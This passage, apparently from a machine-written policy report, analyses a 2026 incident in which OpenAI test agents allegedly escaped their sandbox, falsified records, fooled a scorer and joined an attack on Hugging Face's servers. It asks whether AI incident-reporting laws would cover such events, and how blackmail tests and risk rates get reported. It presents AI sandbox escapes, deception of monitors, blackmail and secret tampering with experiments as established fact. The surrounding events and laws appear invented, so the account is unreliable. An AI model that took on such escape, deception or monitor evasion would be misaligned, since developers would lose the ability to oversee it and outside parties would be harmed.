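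A covered incident could be any of these:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the model down
- unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage
- concealment of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights without permission

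Companies would have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. Only the item about deaths and damage requires that harm occurred. The definition of loss of control is far broader than the one in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* and close to that of Ying and colleagues. A coding agent that cheats on a customer's task has arguably pursued an unintended goal, so on a literal reading the department could receive an enormous number of trivial reports. Companies would also have to decide whether a model had concealed an "intention", an anthropomorphic term in a rule that carries fines.

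All these definitions apply only "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its flaws. The bill's definition of it requires a controlled environment, but the bill does not define "other structured testing". Some exception is necessary, because otherwise every blackmail test would be a reportable incident and companies would have a reason to stop running such tests. But OpenAI's, Anthropic's and the AI Security Institute's intrusions in 2026 all began in tests.

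The sponsors therefore promised more in their press release than the bill clearly delivers. They said the bill "addresses the problems caused by these two recent incidents", meaning the July attack and the Commerce Department's use of an export law to shut down Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The problem with the Anthropic models was their hacking ability, which is not a covered incident, and the July attack might fall under the exception for testing.

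A kill switch also wouldn't have helped much in July, because OpenAI was able to stop its agents once it understood what they were doing. As in Washington, though, the attack became an argument for an existing proposal. A British MP cited it in PoliticsHome to support their "kill-switch" amendment to the UK's Cybersecurity and Resilience Bill, and welcomed the similar American plan.

### Would the July attack have been reportable?

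California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it. At the August hearing, Jonathan Snow, an official in the governor's emergency services office, said the attack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported.

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* makes two claims about SB 53 that don't quite match the law's text (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). It says the law covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

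The law lists four kinds of critical safety incident. The first three are theft of or tampering with model weights that leads to death or injury, a loss of control that leads to death or injury, and harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model using "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk, even if no harm results.

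The exclusion for tests applies only to this kind of deception, as METR notes in a guide to AI regulations. It also covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI designed its July test to measure hacking, so the exclusion probably doesn't apply.

It is harder to decide whether the agents' behaviour met the definition of deception. The falsified records and the long effort to fool the scorer suggest it did. The law also lists cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight among the ways a model could cause a catastrophe. But the falsifications METR found were minor, and OpenAI reported no tampering with the logs that reach its monitors. A program that marks answers may not count as a "control", and exploiting a software flaw to get through a network barrier isn't obviously deception.

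Snow's answer was defensible, but he gave it 16 days before METR published this evidence. His office later told Mission Local, correctly, that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable", but it didn't answer the question about deception.

New York's RAISE Act lists the same four kinds of incident because legislators agreed to rewrite it largely to match California's language, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). The main difference is the deadline. Under the amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a developer has 72 hours to report an incident after determining that it has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe so. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate (2026), so it couldn't have applied in July.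 If it had been in force, whether it applied would have depended on the same argument about deception.

The attack easily fits the Kill Switch Act's description of a model pursuing an unintended goal. The bill's wording allows OpenAI to object that everything happened during structured testing, but it also allows a regulator to reply that Hugging Face's servers were not part of any test.

The bill also may not cover the model that most of the agents ran on. It applies to technology that a company makes available to others and earns money from, and OpenAI never intended to release that model. A few agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was publicly available, and that might be enough to make the attack reportable. But it would be strange for a company's duty to report a break-in to depend on those few agents.

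A second bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), is clearer. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on the same day as the Kill Switch Act. It uses nearly the same four kinds of incident as California, but theft of weights and loss of control count even if nobody is hurt. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis from the Canary Institute, reads this to mean that any model's escape from its testing sandbox would have to be reported within 72 hours. The Institute wants Congress to define "loss of control" to secure this reading.

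That request is sensible because the bill leaves the term undefined. The UN panel's definition would include the July attack because OpenAI could not reliably constrain its agents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*'s definition would exclude it because OpenAI regained control. Whether a company had broken the law would then depend on which researchers' definition was used.

The European Union addresses loss of control in its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers of the most powerful models must always assess four risks: loss of control, weapons such as biological ones, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The code describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and sets no minimum number of deaths. Signatories must also report serious cybersecurity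 breaches involving their models, including cyberattacks and self-exfiltration, within five days. The July attack would probably qualify, at least for the model that was on sale.

| Law, bill or code | Status in July 2026 | Most relevant rule | Deadline | July attack reportable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | In force | Deceiving the developer to subvert controls or monitoring | 15 days | The state said no, but this is arguable |
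| RAISE Act | Not yet in force | Same as SB 53 | 72 hours | No |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill | Pursuing an unintended goal outside testing | 15 days | Unclear |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Loss of control, with no harm required | 72 hours | Probably, depending on the definition |
| EU code of practice | In use by signatories | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | Probably, for the model on sale |

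None of these deadlines would have made the news public sooner, because OpenAI connected its agents to the attack around 20 July and announced it the next day. The rules differ much more in how they would apply to the warning signs in May, when an OpenAI team noticed that agents had reached the internet without permission. Nobody had been hurt, so a rule that requires injury would not have applied. A rule that counts every sandbox escape could have given the government a report roughly six weeks before the attack, if OpenAI's staff had recognised what they were seeing.

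Such a rule would also cover less dramatic incidents. KQED reported that on 20 July OpenAI disclosed a separate incident in which another unreleased model left its sandbox and posted to GitHub, a website where programmers share code.

### Where the legal definitions came from

The staged tests seem to have influenced legal definitions more clearly than the July attack has. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, four months after the first blackmail headlines. Its exclusion for an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior" would make little sense unless the drafters knew that developers stage deception on purpose. New York's law and the FRONTIER Act contain almost the same words. This is good evidence that legislators understood the difference between elicited behaviour and behaviour nobody asked for, but it doesn't show that they learned it from the news.

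Political bargaining also changed the definitions. In a 2025 press release about SB 53, the California State Senate listed "loss of model control" as an incident that companies would have to report, without mentioning injury. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, amendments narrowed some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm". People who remembered the press release would have expected the July attack to be reportable.

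The FRONTIER Act was being drafted before the July attack, though it can look like a reaction to it. A June draft already covered loss of control, even without harm, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff. One of the bill's sponsors, Erin Houchin, called the attack "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026)). Her description of the attack was accurate, but companies would report such incidents to the government confidentially.

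The reporting deadline did change, from 15 days in the June draft to 72 hours in the July bill. The attack may have encouraged this, but New York had already chosen 72 hours. Trahan's office also dated its summary of the bill 21 July (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), the day OpenAI made its announcement, which would have left only a few hours to rewrite the bill.

The attack's influence on later proposals is better documented. OpenAI, which had opposed a stricter California bill in 2024, asked the state to strengthen SB 53. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* attributes the request to the July attack and the law's failure to cover it. If California amends its definition of an incident as a result, that will be a much stronger example of a story changing a law than the Kill Switch Act.

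The 2024 bill, SB 1047, would have required a kill switch and annual outside audits. Eight members of Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the concerns behind it were "hypothetical", and some technology executives called them "science fiction", according to Mission Local. Newsom vetoed the bill, but he argued instead that rules for only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", as KQED reported. It is unclear from these reports whether the comparison with fiction affected his decision.

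Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, told Mission Local, "It turns out we were right, and the critics were wrong." The attack does show that the critics were too quick to dismiss the danger of AI agents acting against their developers' wishes. But SB 1047 was mainly about mass death and crippled infrastructure, and the July attack caused neither. It is fairer to call the attack a "warning shot", as Wiener and two legislators from other states did on 4 September when they asked AI companies to agree a safety pact (KTVU, *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact*, 2026).

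### Trump, Sanders and Burnham

National leaders have interpreted the same events in very different ways. Senator Bernie Sanders, who has called for a pause in AI development, described AI as a runaway train two months before OpenAI's disclosure. The attack gave him a better example of a view he already held.

President Donald Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" on 14 September, the Associated Press reported. Three weeks later he announced a government task force on AI, and in early November he told reporters, "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation". Trump's tone changed more than his position on regulation. The change came after a summer of stories about rogue agents, but also after warnings from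 AI companies and during an election campaign, so we can't tell from the timing alone what caused it.

The July attack disproves the idea that AI acting against its developer's wishes is made up, which is how many people could have understood the word "hoax". It doesn't disprove Trump's narrower remark about extinction, since nobody came close to dying.

In September the UK government responded to such warnings mostly by pointing to testing. A spokesperson said the AI Security Institute had just tested GPT-6 Astra before its release and promised decisions "grounded in the evidence", according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham went further and called for an international agreement that humans must always stay in control of AI. He worried mainly that AI might soon improve itself without human direction,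 which is a different threat model from a sandbox escape.

Burnham wants countries to agree on human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of incidents when the UK leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Few governments are likely to object to human oversight in principle. Disclosure will be harder to negotiate, because governments must decide whether a company has to report an agent that reaches the internet during a test, harms nobody and is switched off within the hour.

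## Which distortions change policy choices

A distortion in accounts of AI escape matters for policy if correcting it would change which measure a government chooses, whom the measure binds, or how urgent it is. Nearly every account gets something wrong, and lawmakers don't have time to correct all of it, so this test is one way to decide which mistakes deserve attention.

Some stories said that the July attack lasted two and a half days and others said more than four, but the difference wouldn't change any rule lawmakers were considering. Other stories implied that a product on sale had carried out the attack, when about 95% of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI never intended to release. A lawmaker who believes the attacker was a product may write a rule that covers products but not the laboratory where the attack began.

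The table applies this test to six common distortions. The last column is a judgement about how clearly a correction would change the decision. It doesn't show that a distortion has already swayed anyone.

| Distortion | Measure it favours | Measure it hides | Strength of the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elicited behaviour told as spontaneous | Withdrawing or banning the model | Limits on what companies let agents do and see | Moderate |
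| Sandbox escape told as self-exfiltration | Hunting for copies of the model | Secure test environments, and authority to stop a test | Strong |
| Capability told as propensity | Checks on the model's motives | Protection against people who misuse it | Strong for hacking, weaker elsewhere |
| Intention language that moves responsibility to the model | Powers to switch the model off | Liability and audits for the company | Moderate |
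| Rates without denominators | A ban or no action, depending on the number | Reports of how often a model had the opportunity | Strong |
| Real failures dismissed as marketing or simple error | No new rule, or a check of the settings | Incident logs, independent investigations and better training | Strong |

### What a staged test says about the remedy

Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in a test scenario where its only other option was to accept being replaced. If it had blackmailed ordinary customers without any prompting, Anthropic should have withdrawn it immediately. The accurate account also matters to businesses that use AI, because a company that gives an agent its whole email archive and nobody to report a problem to has recreated much of the test.

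Clearer instructions may also help. In the tests that led to the break-ins by Anthropic's models, the instructions never specified which systems the models could attack. Anthropic later reran parts of the Claude Opus 4.7 incident with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, and the model went ahead much less often. A lawmaker who thinks models attack people spontaneously has little reason to consider such a simple precaution.

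The case is only moderate because some measures make sense on either reading. Either way, the developer should fix a model that blackmails people under pressure, and anyone who wants safety tests before release would still want them.

Mistaking capability for propensity can make a danger look less urgent than it is. The agents in Palisade Research's copying tests were following instructions. A reader who thinks they acted spontaneously will worry about AI's tendency to copy itself, and may overlook criminals who could already give the same instructions. Better software security and checks on who can use the strongest hacking models would help against those criminals, whatever the model's tendencies.

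Such checks need exceptions for people defending their systems. According to ndurner's *The OpenAI "rogue AI" that wasn't*, commercial models refused to analyse the evidence when Hugging Face investigated the July attack, because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face used a Chinese model on its own machines instead. A law that required models to refuse all hacking work would have made its investigation harder.

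The distinction matters less for behaviour that few people would ask for. Hardly any customer wants an agent that hides its actions from its own operator, so most of the risk of concealment probably comes from the model's own propensity.

### A kill switch for a model that has left

*AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office, claims that OpenAI's models "roamed the internet unchecked for four days". But if a model had really escaped with its weights, the developer couldn't use its own kill switch to stop a copy on someone else's server. Governments would need cloud companies, perhaps in several countries, to find the copies and shut them down.

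In July, OpenAI could still stop its own tests, so correcting the story changes the policy response from finding runaway copies to running safer tests.

A kill switch would be most useful when a developer still runs a dangerous model but won't stop it, or can't stop it quickly because thousands of customers depend on it. Lieu made a better argument for the bill along these lines, which doesn't require any model to have escaped. He wrote that "Emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure," and he wants the government to have options between doing nothing and ordering a worldwide shutdown.

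The legal scholar Kate Klonick argues in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype That Followed* (2026) that the escape story steers lawmakers towards the wrong remedy. In her view, a kill switch addresses a machine that is too powerful, but the July attack exposed a company with too little supervision. She wants mandatory incident reports, independent audits of testing, security standards for laboratories, and liability for harm to outsiders. She also points out that the US government already had something close to a kill switch without the bill, since it had used export controls in June to force Anthropic to withdraw models.

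The agents had defeated a barrier, so Klonick's explanation in July that the models had escaped "because someone left the door open" was too simple. Her proposals hold up better, because a company should report an intrusion and compensate the victim whether or not its agents had to defeat a barrier.

### Who pays when people blame the machine

Saying that an AI "decided" to do something could affect whom a law binds, if it leads people to blame the model and excuse its developer. A court can't make a model pay compensation, so someone else has to take on the model's share of the blame.

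In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases such as one in which an AI system deleted a business's data. Participants divided the fault among the victim, the company providing the AI, the person using it and the AI itself. They then learned that the AI couldn't legally be at fault, and divided the fault again.

About 36% gave the AI some of the fault at first. One participant's answers show what could happen next:

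| Party | First answer | If the company took the AI's share | Second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | 10% | 10% | 25% |
| Company | 40% | 55% | 30% |
| User | 35% | 35% | 45% |
| AI system | 15% | None | None |

The company ended up with less blame than it started with. If the victim had lost $100,000 and the law reduced compensation in proportion to the victim's own fault, the change would cost the victim $15,000.

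In 73% of the answers that had blamed the AI, part of the AI's share of the blame moved to the victim or the user. Some of this is arithmetic, because the remaining percentages must add up to 100. When Nguyen and colleagues counted only increases beyond a proportional adjustment, the figure was 27%.

A law could prevent this by making the company liable for its AI's mistakes, much as employers are often liable for their employees' mistakes. Nguyen and colleagues suggest a narrower rule that would let a victim recover full compensation from any company or user that had handled the AI carelessly. Someone who thinks only about switching off a dangerous machine is unlikely to consider either rule.

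The evidence that news coverage leads people to blame machines is much weaker. Participants who saw more of a mind in everyday AI systems assigned hardly any more fault to the AI, with correlations of about 0.1. That study didn't test stories about rogue AI, and the wording of articles made little difference in Hou and colleagues' experiment. People do blame machines, and victims could lose money as a result, but journalists' choice of verbs may have little effect on that blame.

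### A high rate can mean a small risk

A rate from a test measures how often a model behaves a certain way once it is in a particular situation. The risk in ordinary use also depends on how often that situation arises, which is the opportunity step in the chain from goal to harm.

Suppose a model blackmails somebody in 90% of runs of a test scenario. Suppose also that one real task in 100,000 closely resembles the scenario. Both numbers are invented. The chance that a randomly chosen task leads to blackmail in this way is then

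0.90 × 0.00001 = 0.000009

or nine in a million. If the dangerous situation arose in one task in 1,000 instead, the risk would be 900 in a million. The headline would say 90% in both cases, so it couldn't tell a lawmaker whether the problem was rare or common.

The same headline could also distract from the larger part of the risk. Suppose the model also blackmails somebody in one of every 100,000 tasks that look nothing like the scenario. That would add almost ten cases per million tasks, more than the nine from the scenario itself. Reducing the 90% rate in the scenario to zero would then prevent less than half of the blackmail.

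The calculation also shows why limits on agents' access deserve attention. Halving how often the situation arises would reduce the risk from nine to 4.5 in a million, as would halving the model's tendency to blackmail people.

### A low rate can mean many incidents

Small numbers can be falsely reassuring. Anthropic's first search of its records found three incidents in about 141,000 test runs, or roughly 21 per million. How many incidents to expect at that rate depends on the number of runs:

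| Test runs | Expected incidents |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.02 |
| 141,000 | 3 |
| 1 million | 21 |
| 100 million | About 2,100 |

A small developer that did 1,000 runs would have only about a 2% chance of seeing any incidents, so it could sincerely report that its tests were safe. A developer that did 100 million runs in a year would expect nearly six incidents a day.

The rate is uncertain because it is based on only three incidents. If the runs were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about four to 62 per million. Counting the six runs involved instead of the three incidents would double the estimate.

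These rates come from cybersecurity tests and don't apply to ordinary use, so multiplying 21 per million by the number of questions people ask chatbots would give a frightening but meaningless total. In the tests, the models had instructions to break into a computer, and Anthropic had switched off the usual cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic thinks similar behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, and found that the safeguards in one of its released models would have blocked all three incidents.

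The error could also go the other way. "Unlikely" is Anthropic's judgement rather than a measurement. An agent doing real work may also have passwords and permissions that a test agent lacks. Finding the rate in ordinary use requires measuring it there.

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) notes that existing incident laws require little more than a date and a brief summary. A regulator could receive ten reports from one company and none from another and still not know which was safer, because the first might have run a thousand times as many tests.

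The second company might also never have looked. The Next Web points out that reporting duties begin only when a company knows about an incident, and that finding out is expensive. Anthropic's wider search narrowed 481 million transcripts to 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. A reporting law would therefore also need to require companies to search.

### "Marketing" and "human error"

*New Report Alleges That OpenAI's Rogue-AI Attack Was Actually a Human Failure* (Bolt, 2026) presented human error as an alternative to AI misconduct. *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* (Higgins, 2026) went further, saying that the agents had not been "cheating" or "hacking" and that OpenAI had failed to restrict them properly. OpenAI did fail to restrict them, but the coordinated attack that METR documented was plainly hacking.

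The clearest example of how much this distortion matters is Anthropic's claim, since withdrawn, that its incidents were mainly operational failures. In July, Anthropic was also somewhat reassured that one model had stopped once it recognised its target was real. When Anthropic reran that incident, the model usually continued the attack, so its earlier restraint may have been luck.

Anthropic still believes that properly isolated tests would have prevented the incidents, but it found that its checks before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. Some newer monitors, which look for sabotage and recklessness in a model's written reasoning, caught the other incidents but would have missed the Mythos 5 one. A regulator who had accepted the July explanation would have asked Anthropic to check its internet connections but would have had no reason to ask about its monitors.

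Correcting the "human error" story therefore adds measures without removing any. The Decoder reported that METR wants companies to systematically log such incidents and investigate the most serious, ideally with independent researchers. The investigations would try to establish what drove the agents and how their training had contributed, which would be a waste of time if a bad setting were the only cause.

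The charge of marketing also needs careful treatment. Klonick used the historian Lee Vinsel's term "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts an industry's grandest claims, so that a warning also serves as an advertisement. She thought OpenAI's first account did this, but she made clear that she wasn't accusing the company of staging the attack, and she still wanted tougher rules.

### Whether vivid warnings help

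Defenders of vivid warnings can argue that governments act slowly and that undramatic warnings are easy to ignore. OpenAI didn't end its tests after the early signs of trouble. The day after the company disclosed the attack, Connor Leahy of ControlAI told Fortune (2026) that people in Washington were "already freaking out quite a bit". OpenAI also asked for a tougher California law after the attack.

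Stories that describe AI in human terms also spread well. Freire and colleagues describe a theory that such stories are easy to remember and pass on because people already know how to explain events by beliefs and desires. A lawmaker may remember a story about an AI that threatened an engineer long after forgetting a chart of test results.

The strongest argument for a vivid warning is that a missed danger can do far more harm than a false alarm. Freire and colleagues describe a related theory that people are quick to see agents around them because failing to notice a predator can be fatal, while mistaking a bush for one wastes only a little time.

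This argument supports some measures much better than others. In simple terms, a precaution is worthwhile if it costs less than the chance of harm multiplied by the loss it would prevent. Suppose an attack has a one in 1,000 chance of happening and would cause $1 billion in damage. A measure that would certainly prevent it is worth up to $1 million. That would pay for a lot of incident reporting, but it wouldn't justify shutting down a service whose loss would cost hospitals $50 million. Exaggerating the probability can make both measures look worthwhile.

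The first argument against vivid warnings is that they lead to misdirected rules. The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* describes a hypothetical AI that disables air traffic control and locks out its operators, and argues that "good science fiction makes for bad policy". The bill it criticizes is more careful than this suggests, since it allows milder steps than a shutdown. But Klonick's concern about timing applies even to a careful bill, because governments struggle to replace rules once companies have built their procedures around them. Her example is website cookie notices, which have survived although they are relatively ineffective.

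Exaggeration can also make people doubt a true warning. If a critic shows that 1,200 copies of a model did not escape onto the internet, readers may conclude that nothing serious happened and ignore the roughly 700 agents that did join an attack. This is plausible, but nobody has measured how often it happens with AI.

Research on tornadoes provides some evidence about fatigue, the idea that people stop responding after too many false alarms. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared parts of the United States with different false-alarm rates for tornado warnings. Tornadoes killed and injured more people where the rate was higher, after allowing for other differences. A typical increase in the rate (one standard deviation) went with 12% to 29% more expected deaths.

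*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found more reassuring results in the south-eastern United States. A county's actual false-alarm rate didn't predict whether its residents took protective action. Residents thought the warnings were more accurate than they were. Oddly, those who believed false alarms were more common were more likely to take shelter.

The first study is worth taking seriously because it measures deaths, which matter more than what residents say they do. But if people don't notice how often warnings are wrong, it is hard to see how the errors would make them complacent. Some other difference between the places may explain part of the extra deaths. So the evidence doesn't justify confident predictions of warning fatigue, even for tornadoes.

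AI warnings differ from tornado warnings in ways that could make fatigue better or worse. People who hear a tornado warning know to take shelter, and they know by evening whether the tornado came. People rarely learn what to do from a story about rogue AI, and a forecast of catastrophe may take years to prove wrong. An honest forecast that turns out wrong also differs from a false account of a past event, which critics can expose within days.

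The risk of misdirected rules is therefore a stronger objection to vivid warnings than the risk of fatigue. But it applies only to inaccurate warnings, and a vivid warning can be accurate. An accurate account of the July attack should be alarming enough for most legislators.

### Distortions that make little difference

Some errors make no difference to policy. For example, a story might say that a model blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs when the correct figure is 84%. The story should be corrected, but either figure shows only that the model could do it, not how often it would happen in real workplaces.

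The dispute over whether the July agents were conscious hardly matters for policy on testing either. *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account* (Marcus, 2026) quotes Anil Seth's objection to Patel describing the agents in human terms. In the same post, Seth wrote that the attack showed "the need to massively improve evaluation/sandboxing". Someone who liked Patel's story of rising and falling civilizations could support the same measure.

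The word "rogue" often doesn't change policy choices either, if the rest of the story is accurate. KTVU reported that Wiener and two other state legislators warned of models "going rogue" when they called for a safety pact. Their proposal would have been just as reasonable if they had written "breaking into other companies' systems" instead.

The distinction between misaligned means and misaligned ends matters more in the long run. ndurner prefers to call the July models "means-misaligned", meaning that they pursued the goal they were given but used forbidden methods. An "ends-misaligned" model would pursue a different goal. Either kind would have done the same damage to Hugging Face, and OpenAI would have needed the same stronger barriers that summer. But an ends-misaligned model might behave well in every test until it had a chance to pursue its own goal, so governments deciding how fast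 AI development should go have good reason to find out which kind they are dealing with.

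## How researchers can report risk and uncertainty

Researchers can prevent some of these distortions by stating how uncertain a finding is and which conditions it depends on, in words that journalists and lawmakers can shorten without changing the meaning. Some researchers hesitate to admit doubt because they expect the public to trust them less. Experiments in other fields suggest that this fear is mostly mistaken, as long as researchers express the uncertainty in numbers.

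### How admitting doubt affects trust

To test this fear, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, gave 1,122 people a short text containing a figure, such as the number of unemployed people in the UK. Some saw only the estimate, 1,484,000. Others also saw a range of 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. Instead of the range, a third group read that the estimate was uncertain and "could be somewhat higher or lower". Everyone then rated their trust on a seven-point scale.

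| What people read | Trust in the number | Trust in the writers |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate only | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Estimate and range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Estimate and a vague statement of doubt | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The range lowered trust in the number only slightly, and the drop could be due to chance. The vague statement lowered it by a full point. Across four such experiments with 4,249 people, a range reduced trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, a small effect, and a vague statement reduced it by 0.55. A range had almost no effect on trust in the source.

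The result also held outside the laboratory. In a live BBC News story, some readers saw that unemployment had risen to 3.9%, and others saw the same figure followed by "between 3.7% and 4.1%". Those who saw the range noticed the uncertainty but trusted the number and the statisticians just as much. The word "estimated" alone did little to make readers notice uncertainty, so a researcher who writes "an estimated 84%" has probably conveyed no doubt.

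Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, repeated the comparison with 10,519 people in 12 countries early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Their text said that about 17% of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care. Adding a wide range, from 10% to 34%, lowered trust in the number by only 0.15 points out of seven and had no clear effect on trust in the people who produced it. In a second study, of 2,309 people in the UK, a range did not measurably lower trust, whether the figure was for deaths in the past week or a forecast for the next.

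Kerr and colleagues never found that admitting uncertainty increased trust, so the reason to give a range is that it is accurate. In another study they cite, people who saw a forecast of COVID-19 deaths as a range trusted scientists less. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes research in which 25% to 49% of people took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, but 8% to 20% took it as a sign of the opposite.

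These results may not carry over fully to AI. The BBC's readers already thought well of the statisticians, whereas 74% of Americans told Quinnipiac they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. The studies also tested reactions to uncertainty about a number, such as how many people are unemployed. With AI, the larger uncertainty is often whether the test measured the right thing, and the experiments didn't include caveats of that kind. The findings are therefore a good reason to report a test result with a range, but a weaker guide to how people will react to a wide range for the chance of an AI takeover.

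Readers may also need help judging a range. Van der Bles and colleagues found that doubling or halving the width of the unemployment range hardly changed how uncertain people thought the number was. A researcher whose range is too wide to support a conclusion should say so beside the range.

### What people understand by "likely"

Experts often use words such as "likely" to avoid sounding more precise than they are, but official bodies define the word differently. US intelligence agencies define it as a probability of 55% to 80%, according to *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019). *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* lists 60% to 90% for NATO, 66% to 90% for the European Food Safety Authority, and 66% to 100% for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC).

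Ordinary readers vary even more in how they interpret probability words. Wintle and colleagues showed sentences from US intelligence reports to 924 people and asked for the lowest and highest probabilities the authors could have meant. On average, these ranges overlapped with the official ones by only 32%. Printing the numbers in brackets after each word raised the overlap to 66%. A link to a table of definitions raised it only to 39%, partly because fewer than half of the readers with the link opened it.

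"Unlikely" caused the most disagreement, which is a problem for AI because reassuring assessments depend on the word. In August 2026, for example, Anthropic said it was "very unlikely" that it had missed severe, pervasive misalignment in its models. That phrase means 5% to 20% on the American intelligence scale and below 10% on the IPCC's. Anthropic may have had a far smaller number in mind, but a lawmaker can't tell, and a 15% chance would call for a very different policy from a 0.1% chance. When readers see only words, they also tend to overestimate low probabilities and underestimate high ones, according to the European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*.

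METR's finding that companies' internal agents could "plausibly" start a rogue deployment is even harder to interpret, because "plausibly" isn't on any of these scales. One reader could take it to mean 10% and another 60%.

The IPCC also separates likelihood from confidence. Likelihood is the chance that something is true or will happen. Confidence depends on how good the evidence is and how well different pieces of it agree. *Imprecise Uncertain Reasoning* quotes a US government climate report that uses both in one sentence. The report says extreme heat is "virtually certain" to become more frequent and intense as the world warms, and adds "high confidence" in brackets.

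AI researchers could report likelihood and confidence separately. Suppose two researchers each estimate a 10% chance that a certain model will leave its sandbox. One has watched it do so in 100 of 1,000 realistic runs, and the other guessed after reading two papers. They should report the same likelihood with different levels of confidence, because a single new experiment could move the guess to 1% or 40% but would barely change the measured rate.

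### What to state about a test

A public statement about an AI safety test should cover the seven things below. The example is the 2025 blackmail test of Claude Opus 4.

| What to state | In the blackmail test |
|---|---|
| The model's instructions | To consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals |
| The options it had | Blackmail the engineer or accept replacement |
| The number of runs | Not published, so nobody can calculate a margin of error for the 84% |
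| The comparison | Ideally, runs with the same emails but no threat of replacement, which the later study of 16 models included |
| Other explanations | The model may have been continuing a dramatic story, or following the hint about long-term goals |
| What nobody tested | Agents with real colleagues, real emails and someone to report a problem to |
| What would change the authors' minds | For example, an equal rate of blackmail without the threat would count against self-preservation as the cause |

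Most of this fits in a short paragraph. Researchers probably leave out the last item most often. Summerfield and colleagues considered a similar omission perhaps the most important mistake in ape language research, where researchers never set out which more ordinary explanations they had to rule out. If nobody can name a result that would count against scheming, an experiment can't provide much support for it.

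Researchers should be particularly careful about quoting a model's written reasoning as its motive, because that reasoning can omit what influenced the model's behavior. Summerfield and colleagues describe a study in which models received hints about the answers to multiple-choice questions. The hints often changed the models' answers, but the models mentioned them in their written reasoning in only 20% to 30% of those cases.

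### Putting a margin of error on a rate

The UK's AI Security Institute found that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, or 21%. If the Institute ran the same test again, it would probably get a somewhat different number. A confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit the observed count reasonably well. One good method for counts like this is the Wilson interval:

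(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of runs, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.209 and n = 43, the interval runs from about 11% to 35%. "Nine of 43 runs (21%, with a 95% interval of 11% to 35%)" is short enough for a press release, and it shows that the result isn't a fluke, though the rate could easily be off by ten percentage points.

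Many papers use a simpler formula, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), which is based on the central limit theorem (CLT). It fails when there are few runs and the rate is close to zero. For instance, Kimi K2.6 secretly altered an experiment in one of 20 runs. The simple formula gives an interval from −5% to 15%, although a negative rate is impossible. The Wilson interval is 1% to 24%. If a model does nothing wrong in 20 runs, the simple formula gives an interval from 0% to 0%, but 20 runs can't prove that the model would never misbehave.

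*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends the Wilson method or a Bayesian one for small tests. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) simulated tests with 15 results and found that a standard 95% interval (the t-interval) contained the true rate only 72% of the time, compared with 96% for the Wilson interval.

### What a clean record can show

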